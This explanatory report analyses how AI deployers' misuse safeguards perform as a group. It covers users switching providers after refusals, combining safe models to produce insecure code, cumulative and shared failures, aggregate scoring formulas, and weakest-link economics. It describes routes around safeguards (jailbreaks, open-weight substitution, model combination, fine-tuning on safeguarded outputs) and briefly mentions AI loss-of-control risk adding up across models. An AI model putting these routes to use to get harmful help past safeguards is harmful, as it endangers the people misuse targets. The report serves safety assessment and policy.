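# Assessing the safety of AI deployers as a group

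## What is judged when a whole group of AI deployers is assessed?

Organisations that offer AI systems take measures against harmful use, such as refusing requests, blocking answers and banning accounts. Testers mostly examine these measures one model or one company at a time. An ecosystem-level assessment examines how much harm people can still do with AI across all the organisations together, given that a user turned away by one company can go to another.

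Suppose a man asks two companies' chatbots to plan a smear campaign against a politician, and both refuse, as their makers intended. He then finds a website that hosts an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and that model writes the plan.

Something close to this happened in October 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help with a six-part plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the campaign probably ran on locally hosted Chinese models.

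The evidence for that last step is indirect. The user's reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open-weight models, in connection with a much wider operation. OpenAI could see only the activity on its own products, and it does not show that either model wrote the Takaichi plan. The staff may have written it themselves. The campaign did not get far, either. The most popular of its memes that OpenAI found on Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, had 108 views. But other users do seem to combine different companies' products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other video models. It also describes a group of accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware, and to ask what they could automate through DeepSeek.

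### The chain from developer to user

In the shortest deployment chain, one company trains the model and runs the chatbot. Neumann and Singh describe a longer chain in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, where one organisation supplies the model for a customer-service chatbot, a second hosts it, a third adds guardrails and its own documents, and the user's settings affect the output. The chain may also include a reseller, such as a software vendor that wraps another firm's model in its own product.

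The developer's safeguards are built into the model. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, try to erase particular knowledge afterwards, or train the model to refuse harmful requests. The great advantage of these measures is that they remain in the model wherever it is used, but they are imperfect. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that users get round refusals with jailbreaks (prompts worded to defeat the training) and that current methods of erasing knowledge are fragile.

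A cloud host runs the model on its own computers, so it can filter inputs and outputs and monitor for abuse. It can also turn these safeguards off. An older version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* listed a "No filters" setting for approved customers. Microsoft still lets certain customers apply for modified filters and modified abuse monitoring, with stricter conditions for some advanced models, and warns that it may detect abuse less accurately when no human reviews the traffic. There may be good reasons for each exemption, but two customers can rent the same model from the same host and get different safeguards, so a test at the default settings describes only one customer's safeguards.

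The application builder, or the reseller if it does this work, writes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), connects the model to documents and tools, and may add its own moderation. Neumann and Singh stress that these additions can reinforce one another or cancel out, and that each party generally sees only the parts it manages. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, a forum essay, goes further and claims that the laboratories cannot see what customers do with their models on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service. This is one security practitioner's assertion, though it fits the pattern Neumann and Singh describe.

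When users download a model and run it themselves, they become the host, and filters, monitoring and account bans exist only if they build them. The only other safeguards are those the developer managed to build into the model's parameters.

### Deployer, ecosystem, safeguard, adequacy

A deployer, in the broad sense used here, is any organisation that makes an AI system available to users. This includes developers with their own products, cloud hosts, resellers, and companies that build on someone else's model. The EU's AI Act uses the word more narrowly. Its definition, as reproduced by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, covers a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for private, non-professional use. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, a bank with a chatbot on its website is probably a deployer, but a customer who types in a question is not.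 Under the Act, a company that develops a system and markets it under its own name is a "provider". The Act also has separate terms for importers and distributors, and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six main categories of actor in all. Any of them is a deployer in the broad sense if users reach an AI system through it.

In this report, the ecosystem is the set of all deployers through which users can reach a given capability, including the hosts of downloadable models. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) instead uses the word for the institution around a single deployment, along with its incentives, staff training and legal setting. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) uses it for the network of auditors, investors, regulators and others who hold AI companies to account.

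A safeguard is a measure that prevents, detects or stops harmful use or behaviour of a deployed system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts technical safeguards by stage into techniques for building safer models, monitoring and control during use, and tools such as watermarks that help people trace AI output afterwards. It also notes that there is little evidence on how well they work across real uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) recommends layering safeguards, since a second layer may catch what the first misses. This reasoning applies within one product, where a harmful request has to get past every layer, but not across competing products, where a user needs only one whose safeguards fail.

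Adequacy means that the remaining risk is below a level stated in advance. The AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

### What one developer can establish

Clymer and colleagues give an unusually detailed example of a thorough provider-level assessment. They imagine a developer whose assistant, without safeguards, would give real help with some large-scale harm, and they write the developer's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. This argument has to establish that, with safeguards, the assistant does not push expected harm above a threshold. The developer is concerned about novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

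The evidence comes from a red team, people whom the developer pays to break the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. The red team then tries to get the assistant to answer them, in any order and with any wording, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent on evasion. Account bans would keep interrupting the exercise, so the developer does not enforce them. Instead, it tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty, estimated from a separate team's attempts to get around the identity checks.

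Next the developer turns hours into risk. For a scenario $A$ the formula is

$$R(A) = aD\int_0^\infty p_A(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the expected number of attempts, $D$ the expected damage from a successful one, $f(t)$ the distribution of the time novices will invest, and $p_A(t)$ the probability of success after time $t$. The "uplift" from the assistant is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk without it, $R(A_{\text{post}}) - R(A_{\text{none}})$. (The printed equation for the second term contains the success curve for the unsafeguarded assistant, evidently a slip, since the definitions call for the curve with no assistant.)

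Safeguards enter by stretching the success curve:

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

A novice who makes $Q$ requests a day needs $r/Q$ days to make $r$ requests, plus $E(r)$ days to get them past the safeguards. If thirty days with the unsafeguarded assistant would give him a one in ten chance of success, and evading the safeguards takes another sixty, he reaches that chance only on day ninety. Most novices may have given up by then.

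The developer keeps the red team working after release and promises to correct the deployment within a month if the risk estimate is on course to reach the threshold. In a simulation with example settings, risk took three months to pass the threshold after a jailbreak defeated every safeguard, so a correction within a month would have been soon enough. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and that it suits harms that need many requests over weeks much better than harms that need only a few.

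Other companies' assistants play little part in this. The red team may use them as tools for breaking the assistant under test, but the model assumes that a novice never switches to one. It assumes he makes the same requests in the same order as he would have without safeguards, and only spends longer on them.

The baseline is ambiguous too. Clymer and colleagues describe it in their summary as a world without *this* assistant, but in the formal model as "No AI assistant deployed". On the first reading, rival products are still available, so the result is a marginal risk, the amount one product adds to what people can already get. On the second, no AI help is available, so the uplift is larger. Neither version accounts for a refused user moving to another company's assistant. If he moves on day two and succeeds, the first developer's safety case is still true. It even slightly overstates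 the risk from that developer's product, because he spent less time on it than the model assumed. This is consistent with the purpose of the analysis, which was to bound what one assistant contributes, but it doesn't show whether novices can get help from AI.

### The question for the group

An assessor of the group must specify a capability, a kind of user, a set of deployers $S$ and a level of risk, then ask whether such users, free to move among all the deployers in $S$, can do more expected harm with that capability than the specified level allows. The formula above still applies if $p_A(t)$ is replaced with $p_S(t)$, the chance of success for a user who can divide their $t$ days among the members of $S$ however they like.

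Each choice can change the answer. Almost any current model can draft hostile social media posts, so $S$ is enormous for that capability, but it may be small for expert help with a pathogen. The membership of $S$ can also change. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the limits of governing AI model by model, explain that extra computation at the time of use lets small models match larger ones. They cite a version of Qwen with about 4 billion parameters that performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers applied such a technique. They therefore expect some malicious users to turn to open-weight models instead of jailbreaking a company's model. An assessor who identifies the members of $S$ by model size or by how well known the developer is will miss some.

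Users differ as much as models do. The novice of the safety case has a few weeks and a limited budget, and whether he makes any progress may depend on having a convenient website. OpenAI judged that the operation behind the Takaichi campaign had at least hundreds of staff and its own local installations. A finding about the novice is almost no evidence about such an operation. If the assessor restricts $S$ to the large companies' chatbots, the group may pass easily while the man in the opening example still gets his plan from the third site he visits.

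Assessing deployers as a group is different from ranking companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the safety policies that AI companies have published. For safeguards against misuse, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind score highest at 40% each, and the others score between 10% and 30%. These scores measure written commitments and are useful for putting pressure on a particular company. If the top three rose to 90%, the average would rise considerably, but nothing would change for someone who already relies on a company scoring 10%. If every company improved by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same even though the group had become safer. Hosts that have never published a policy get no score, though one of them may matter most to the group's safety.

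A separate literature examines single products with many parts. Neumann and Singh describe a workplace support chatbot to which an employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his messages about deadlines, another service classifies the case as a crisis, and he ends up with a formal report on file, though no single component behaved very oddly. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents for audits of this kind of integration and kept 58, of which nearly two-thirds propose a method rather than apply an existing one. The weak link in the title is a part inside a system, and someone could repair every such link in one product without affecting what its competitors supply.

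Research on interacting AI agents also addresses a different problem. Goemans and colleagues mention cascading failures, in which agents in connected systems such as financial markets trigger failures in one another. Deployers can fail as a group without communicating, because the user takes the request from one to the next.

### How much work exists under this name

No established literature addresses whether AI deployers' safeguards are adequate when taken together. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, lists assessing safeguards as an open problem and describes studies of cross-platform dynamics as uncommon. It suggests tracing the abusive images in circulation back to the models that made them, a measurement no company could produce alone.

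The nearest method that uses the word "ecosystem" comes from *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies people whom every available system fails, such as a good candidate whom every employer's algorithm rejects. Its "failure matrix" has a row for each person and a column for each system, with a 1 wherever the system got the person wrong. A row of all 1s is a systemic failure. In commercial systems for speech, images and text, across eleven datasets, such rows were more common than they would be if the systems' errors were independent. When one company's system improved, on average only 10% of the improvement was on cases that all the others got wrong.

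For misuse, each row of the matrix is a harmful request, and a 1 means that the deployer let it through. A user needs only one deployer to let a request through, so it is better for the deployers to fail on the same requests, whereas shared failures are the worst case for job applicants. Suppose three deployers each let through two of ten requests. If they all let through the same two, the group stops eight. If they let through six different ones, the group stops only four, although each deployer still lets through two.

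Assessors can therefore use the matrix and the safety case's method of estimating risk from effort. For experience of judging many suppliers at once, they have to look outside AI, to DNA order screening, tobacco shop inspections, the control of drug wholesalers and bank supervision.

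## How can every deployer pass its own test while the group fails?

Both chatbots that refused to plan the smear campaign did what their makers intended, but the man still got his plan. Testing each company separately misses that case and at least three others. A user can combine services that are harmless on their own, small risks that each company accepts can add up, and different companies' products can fail the same person. These problems affect different people, and fixing one can make another worse.

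### Substitution

A refused user can get help elsewhere only if he knows of another service, can switch to it easily, and finds the capability he needs there behind weaker safeguards. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) question whether the first two conditions hold. Malicious users may not realise which model would help them most, and may stay with a famous but less capable one. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a company's chatbot to an open-weight model can require computing power and technical work.

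Some services, such as OpenRouter, remove much of that work by hosting open-weight models for their customers. OpenRouter offers many companies' models through a single account. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that open-source models accounted for about a third of the text that OpenRouter's customers processed in late 2025. Most of this use is presumably innocent, so the figure shows only that the alternatives are easy to reach.

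Users gain more from switching models when the models differ more. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) estimated how several factors changed the usefulness of models' answers to people planning fraud. The most and least helpful models differed by 4.82 on its scale for how actionable the answers were. The type of fraud made a difference of 1.92, and the jailbreaking method made almost none (0.03). In these tests, switching models helped a would-be fraudster far more than switching jailbreaks. But the absolute gain was small, because even the most helpful models rarely gave more than he could have found with a basic internet search.

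A refusal test misses substitution because the company counts each harmful request it refuses as a success, wherever the user goes next. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues has the same gap because it assumes users stay with one assistant. None of these figures shows how many users actually leave.

Substitution is irrelevant to accidents, because someone who receives dangerous medical advice was not seeking it and would not have gone looking for it after another company refused to give it. Substitution also can't occur while only one deployer offers the capability, so a good test of that deployer is then a good test of the group.

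### Combination

One service may be able to do a harmful task but refuse, while another doesn't refuse but can't do the task well enough. A user with access to both can sometimes complete the task without bypassing either one's safeguards.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested pairs of this kind. They formally describe an attacker who has a set of models and can choose a different one at every turn, so the usual test of one model is the special case of a set with one member. On 300 tasks that called for deliberately insecure code, Claude 3 Opus and the open-weight Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time together, but neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. To check that the pairing caused the gain, the researchers also ran their procedure with the same model in both roles, and these two models again stayed at about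 3% or below.

That pair showed the largest gain. Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, succeeded on 24% of the tasks alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus. Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25% to 31% with Opus and did not improve with the weakest of the three Claude models. GPT-4 graded the results in place of security experts, and Claude generated the tasks, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real attacks. But grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%. Success tended to rise as either model in a pair became more capable, so newer pairs may well do better than these older ones.

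A later paper on hazardous chemistry, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin et al., 2026), found that help from a safeguarded frontier model could close about 40% of the performance gap between an open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model.

One company's capable model can pass a test of its safeguards because none of its answers is harmful, while another company's weaker model passes a test of dangerous capabilities because it can't do the task. An assessor who read both reports would find nothing wrong with either. A company can include other models in its tests, but the result may no longer hold once somebody releases a new one. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers continue such tests for as long as a model is in use.

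Combining models is a concern for tasks that divide well. Such tasks also exist outside AI. For example, a customer can split a DNA order among several companies. Many harms need no combination, since a single message can be abusive and a single wrong answer about a medicine can hurt someone. Combination also adds little for users who can do the difficult part themselves, such as a skilled programmer who can write insecure code without AI. If one available model will do the whole job, the problem is substitution rather than combination.

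### Accumulation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If, for illustration, one weekly user in a million follows bad health advice from a chatbot and ends up in hospital, that is 700 people a week. If ten companies have equal shares of the users and each tolerates up to 100 such cases a week, each has 70 cases and passes its own test.

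Nobody in this example meant any harm or moved from one chatbot to another. If a single company had served all 700 million users, the same 700 people would have gone to hospital, but that company would have failed its own test. With the market divided among ten companies, no company's test counts all 700 injuries.

A test that reports only a failure rate also leaves out how many people are exposed. If a model answers one health question in a thousand dangerously, its score is the same whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. Williams and colleagues expect this kind of harm to grow with the number of people exposed, and they count mental health crises and help with suicide attempts as examples.

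They also describe a slower process they call a "boiling frog" effect, in which several companies relax their safeguards one after another, each by an amount that looks small next to what competitors already allow. If each of ten such decisions raises the total risk by 5% from its previous level, the total ends up 63% higher. A marginal-risk assessment that uses competitors as the baseline allows this because every relaxation becomes part of the baseline for the next. A fixed baseline would at least reveal the cumulative increase. Williams and colleagues mention the models available in 2023 as one such baseline.

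The risk of losing control of an AI system could add up in the same way. They write that if one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, two such models could double that chance. If the events are independent, doubling is nearly exact, and ten models would have a 9.6% chance of causing at least one event. If the models shared a hidden flaw, the events would tend to coincide. At least one event would then be less likely than if they were independent, but several models would be more likely to fail at once.

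The evidence for accumulation is weaker than the evidence for combination. Williams and colleagues argue from principle and have no data on how often these harms occur. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the numbers in the hospital example could be off by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

Accumulation also matters much less for harms that need only one source. Once ten websites offer the same template for a fraudulent email, an eleventh hardly helps a criminal who already knows about them, though it may still reach one who doesn't.

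### Shared failure

A patient asks a health chatbot whether he can take two medicines together and gets a wrong answer. He then checks with another company's chatbot. If both companies built on the same model, the second chatbot may well give him the same wrong answer, making him more confident in it.

The companies' own accuracy tests don't measure how often two chatbots are wrong on the same question. If each chatbot gets 5% of questions wrong, both could be wrong on the same 5%, or on only one question in 400 if their errors are independent. Each company would report a 5% error rate in either case.

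Toups and colleagues compared commercial AI systems with this independence baseline. In a set of 2,000 spoken digits, systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google misidentified 22%, 26% and 47% of the recordings. If their errors had been independent, all three would have misidentified the same recording about 2.7% of the time, but they did so 12.9% of the time. One company's progress did not necessarily reduce these shared failures. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon improved its system for detecting the sentiment of a text. On one dataset, the system stopped failing on 78 texts that both competitors got wrong, but it started failing on 78 others that they also got wrong, so the number of texts that all three systems got wrong stayed the same.

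In medicine, shared failures can affect some patients more than others. Two models that classify skin lesions failed together on the darkest skin 8.2% more often than expected if their errors were independent, and on the lightest skin 1.5% less often. Shared failures also occur among doctors. Two dermatologists agreed in their successes and errors even more than the models did, but their agreement didn't vary significantly with skin colour.

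Language models also make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used published answers from two leaderboards to study questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the first leaderboard, which had 71 models and three wrong options per question, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. On the second, which had 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A second supplier may therefore help less as models improve, although better models also make fewer mistakes.

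Programs written by AI may have the same weakness. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, running 23 different models, write 48 versions of one program. The versions had substantial failures in common.

#### How much of this is just hard questions?

Two models can agree on a wrong answer because they have the same weakness, or because the question is hard for everyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author with the leaderboard study, reanalysed data from the same leaderboards, accounting for question difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less often than expected.

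But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample has the same weakness, the questions it affects will look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, the models looked almost uncorrelated, and the correlation appeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that they cannot tell which explanation is right for this leaderboard. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement, so choosing a baseline is partly a matter of judgement.

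Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models (703 pairs) on ten benchmarks to see whether more similar models make more of the same mistakes. They measured similarity by giving the models open-ended prompts and checking how much space a program saved by compressing two models' answers together, after correcting for the characters the answers contained. Excess agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Whether the answers had similar meanings made almost no difference (0.141 against 0.139). The estimate of chance agreement allows for wrong answers that attract all models, but it appears to use each model's overall error rate, so it may still count some agreement as correlation when the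 questions are simply hard for all the models. Some pairs seem to be better second opinions than others, but even the least similar pairs made the same mistakes more often than chance predicts.

The patient with two medicines comes to the same harm whether the two models share a defect or the question was difficult, and Toups and colleagues make the same point about their own results. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy. If the question was difficult, a wider choice of chatbots won't help him much, and he would do better to ask a pharmacist.

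#### Who loses when systems fail alike?

Hiring is the standard example, though the results are mixed. Kim and colleagues simulated twenty firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview from any firm. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20% got none, though some may have been wrong for the job.

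They then simulated a market where each firm had one post to fill. Applicants who found work did best when every firm used the same model, because the applicants it favoured received several offers and could choose the firm they liked most. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that relying on one algorithm makes applicants more likely to be rejected for every job. But they accept that several algorithms provide more information than one, if each is as good as the single algorithm would have been.

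Deployers may also share a weakness through the filters they add to a model. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guardrails, models that screen text for policy violations, against the rules of various platforms. For Instagram, their average score was 0.715 on hate speech but only 0.273 on identity misrepresentation, where the maximum is 1 and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. A low average doesn't prove that the guardrails missed the same posts. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared the verdicts of three guardrails and found that MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard gave similar verdicts, while Llama Guard's differed. A deployer that switches guardrails may therefore get different errors or similar ones, depending on the products.

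If every deployer installed the same good guardrail, substitution would be less of a problem, because a refused user would gain less by moving to another company. But whatever the guardrail missed would get past every deployer, and a harmless question that it blocked by mistake would get no answer from any of them.

Shared failure is mainly a problem for people who want a correct or fair result. For misuse, as in the earlier example of three deployers and ten requests, it is worse if deployers fail on different requests than if they fail on the same ones.

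### Do good provider-level tests already allow for alternatives?

A defender of company-by-company testing could reply that a competent assessor already considers what else is available. Williams and colleagues examined the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025, and at least six of the organisations (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models.

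OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss is an example. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared a version deliberately adapted for misuse with existing frontier models and found it less capable, on average, than OpenAI's own o3. This is a more demanding test than checking whether the released model refuses harmful requests. But OpenAI hosted o3 behind safeguards, and anyone can run gpt-oss without them. Someone whom o3 refuses to help may still benefit from a somewhat weaker model that doesn't refuse. According to the paper, the release may still add some new biological risk.

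A company's marginal risk can fall while the group's risk rises. Suppose a competitor releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards. Malicious users can now use that model instead, so the first company's model adds less to what they can already do, and its assessed marginal risk falls. The versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks that Williams and colleagues examined allowed each company to lower its own safeguards in that situation.

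OpenAI and Anthropic both attached conditions to relaxing their safeguards in response to a competitor. OpenAI said it would announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and go ahead only if the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully increase. Anthropic said it would acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the US government. These are serious conditions, and a company can reasonably ask why it should keep a safeguard that no longer protects anyone. But it would have to judge how capable the competitor's model is, how well that model's safeguards work, and how relaxing its own would change the overall risk. Williams and colleagues point out that competitors may keep their safeguards confidential and that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of evaluating even their own.

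The defender's reply is strongest on the problem of models being used in combination. A company can give its red team other companies' models as tools, which the safety case by Clymer and colleagues already permits, and can repeat the test when an important new model appears. Leaderboards can also help detect some shared failures, because they often put the same questions to many models. Kim and colleagues used such results and urge leaderboard operators to track correlations between models continuously.

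Accumulation is harder for a company to assess alone, because it would need its competitors' user numbers and incident records. It may also have little reason to ask for them if its own contribution looks negligible. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company could argue that its own lack of protection made no difference, because the other mines would have made him ill anyway. They write that a court in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

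## How can the safeguards of many deployers be combined into one measure?

An assessor who has tested every deployer usually has to reduce the list of scores to one number that a regulator can compare with a limit. The same ten deployers can score 98% or 50%, depending on the formula. Both figures can be correct, because the first applies to the average user and the second to someone looking for the weakest deployer.

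### Ten deployers, several scores

Suppose ten deployers offer the same dangerous capability. Nine block 99% of harmful attempts, and the tenth, which has 2% of all usage, blocks 50%. Let $b_i$ be the share of harmful attempts that deployer $i$ blocks, $w_i$ its share of usage, and $n$ the number of deployers.

The simplest measure is the share of deployers whose block rate reaches a pass mark $\tau$:

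$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[b_i\ge\tau]$$

The bracketed term is 1 for a deployer that passes and 0 for one that fails. With a pass mark of 95%, the group scores 90%. If the assessor counts usage instead of deployers, the share becomes $\sum_i w_i\mathbf{1}[b_i\ge\tau]$, or 98%.

An average also takes account of how well each deployer does. The plain average of the ten block rates is 94.1%. The usage-weighted average is

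$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i b_i = 0.98\times 0.99+0.02\times 0.50 = 98.0\%$$

The weakest link is $\min_i b_i$, which is 50%.

The last of these formulas gives the chance that someone who makes one attempt at each deployer succeeds at least once. If failures are independent, it is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n} b_i = 1-0.99^9\times 0.50 = 54.3\%$$

Which improvements seem worth making also depends on the measure. The table compares bringing the tenth deployer up to the standard of the others with cutting the failures of the other nine by a factor of ten. In the last row, a lower figure is better.

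| Measure | Now | Tenth raised to 99% | Nine raised to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deployers that pass (mark 95%) | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Plain average | 94.1% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| Usage-weighted average | 98.0% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Weakest link | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| Chance of success with one attempt at each | 54.3% | 9.6% | 50.4% |

The two improvements are almost equally good by the usage-weighted average. But the first cuts the chance of success by more than 80% for someone willing to try all ten deployers, while the second hardly changes it.

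All these figures are for single attempts. If attempts are independent, someone who makes $k_i$ attempts at deployer $i$ succeeds at least once with probability $1-\prod_i b_i^{k_i}$. Five attempts at the tenth deployer give a 97% chance of success, and a hundred attempts at one of the others give 63%. A 99% block rate is weak protection against a user who keeps trying, unless the deployer notices the attempts and bans them.

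### When failures coincide

Suppose the nine good deployers all install the same guardrail, so an attempt that gets past one gets past all nine. Someone who tries all ten deployers then faces only two different safeguards, and their chance of getting past at least one falls to $1-0.99\times0.50=50.5\%$. But the chance that all nine fail on the same attempt rises from $0.01^9$, or $10^{-18}$, to 1%.

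The first change is small because the tenth deployer is so weak. Its own failure rate is 50%, and all ten failure rates add up to 59%, so the chance of getting through somewhere must be between 50% and 59% however the failures are related. An assessor worried about that person can manage without knowing the correlations. The correlations matter much more to someone who relies on several systems to check one another, like the patient who asked two chatbots about his medicines.

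A study of commercial systems by Toups and colleagues gives some evidence of how far real systems are from independence. The rate at which all three systems failed on the same input was often about half the failure rate of the most accurate one. If the nine safeguards behaved like that, all of them would fail on about 0.5% of attempts, which is far closer to 1% than to $10^{-18}$. This is only a rough guide, because those systems classified speech, images and text and were not designed to block misuse.

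Models from different companies also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some answers may have leaked into the training data, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Statisticians sometimes express such correlations as an effective number of independent sources. For $N$ sources whose errors have an average correlation $\rho$, it is

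$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running on the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent (70.2%). For the three companies' models above, the formula gives an effective number of about 1.1 to 1.2. The effective number describes how much each extra forecast improves an average of several forecasts. It does not give the chance that several safeguards will fail on the same request, so an assessor has to measure that directly.

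Tieman and Markou borrow from ecology the idea that several components doing the same job protect a system only if they respond differently to the same disturbance. An assessor can check this by using a failure matrix to count the requests that every deployer lets through. This count is worth reporting even if the assessor also reports how far it exceeds chance, because, as Jo and colleagues showed, the excess depends on the baseline.

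### The economics of the weakest link

Economists have studied similar questions about public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped pay for them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the supply of such a good can be the sum of everyone's contributions, but it can also be the smallest contribution, as with the links of a chain, or the largest, when one success is enough for the whole community.

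Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the three cases with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the total effort of its builders. If the wall varies in height, the city's safety depends on the lowest point. If there are several walls, only the highest one matters. Deployers' safeguards are like the wall of varying height when a user refused by one deployer can move to another. Hiring algorithms are like the several walls when a job applicant needs only one employer's algorithm to judge him correctly.

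Hirshleifer found that people undersupply a public good most severely in the best-shot case, where only the largest contribution counts. They undersupply it less when contributions add up, and much less again in the weakest-link case, where the smallest contribution decides the outcome and nobody can slack off and rely on the others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed the pattern in experiments.

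That sounds encouraging, but Varian's model shows what happens when contributors differ. Each has a benefit $v_i$ if the system works and pays $c_i$ for each unit of effort $x_i$. With two contributors, the first chooses $x_1$ to maximise

$$v_1P(\min(x_1,x_2))-c_1x_1$$

where $P$ is the probability that the system works. He will match the other's effort up to the level he would have chosen for himself, but he gains nothing by exceeding it. The contributor with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost therefore determines how reliable the system is.

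To apply this model to the ten deployers, we can assume for illustration that $P(x)=1-e^{-x}$, that every deployer gains 1 from a working system, and that a unit of effort costs 0.01 for nine of them and 0.50 for the tenth. If each had its own system, the nine would choose 99% reliability and the tenth 50%. If they share a weakest-link system, they can reach at most 50% without coordination. The ten together would be best off at 94%, because the nine would gain more from the extra reliability than the tenth would lose from the extra effort. Varian also shows that such systems tend to become less reliable as more contributors with differing costs join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high cost of effort.

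Real deployers don't behave quite like this. The nine in the example haven't cut their safeguards to match the tenth's, and some real companies protect their models far better than their competitors do. They have their own customers, reputations and legal risks to consider. Hirshleifer's encouraging result also assumes that every contributor suffers when the weakest one fails. A deployer whose users harm strangers may suffer little of the harm itself. If so, its $v_i$ is close to zero and it has little reason to make an effort.

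Varian's conclusion about liability may be more useful. He finds that making those who cause a failure compensate everyone else doesn't generally work in the weakest-link case, because everyone's effort is necessary and a party that expects full compensation has little reason to make an effort. He recommends a negligence rule, in which a court sets a level of due care and holds liable only those who fell short of it. In the example, that level would be the effort that gives 94% reliability.

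### The cheapest way to get the harmful result

The weakest link is a block rate, and a block rate doesn't show how much trouble a user must go to. An assessor can instead estimate the least money or time with which a stated user obtains the harmful result from any deployer or combination of deployers:

$$C_q(S)=\min\{c : p_S(c)\ge q\}$$

Here $p_S(c)$ is the success curve for the set of deployers $S$, as before, $c$ is measured in money or time, and $q$ is the chance of success that the assessor considers high enough to matter.

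If each attempt takes an hour and $q$ is 95%, a user who goes straight to the tenth deployer needs five hours. Without the tenth deployer, the user would need about 300 hours, assuming that no deployer bans them and that each attempt's outcome is independent of the others.

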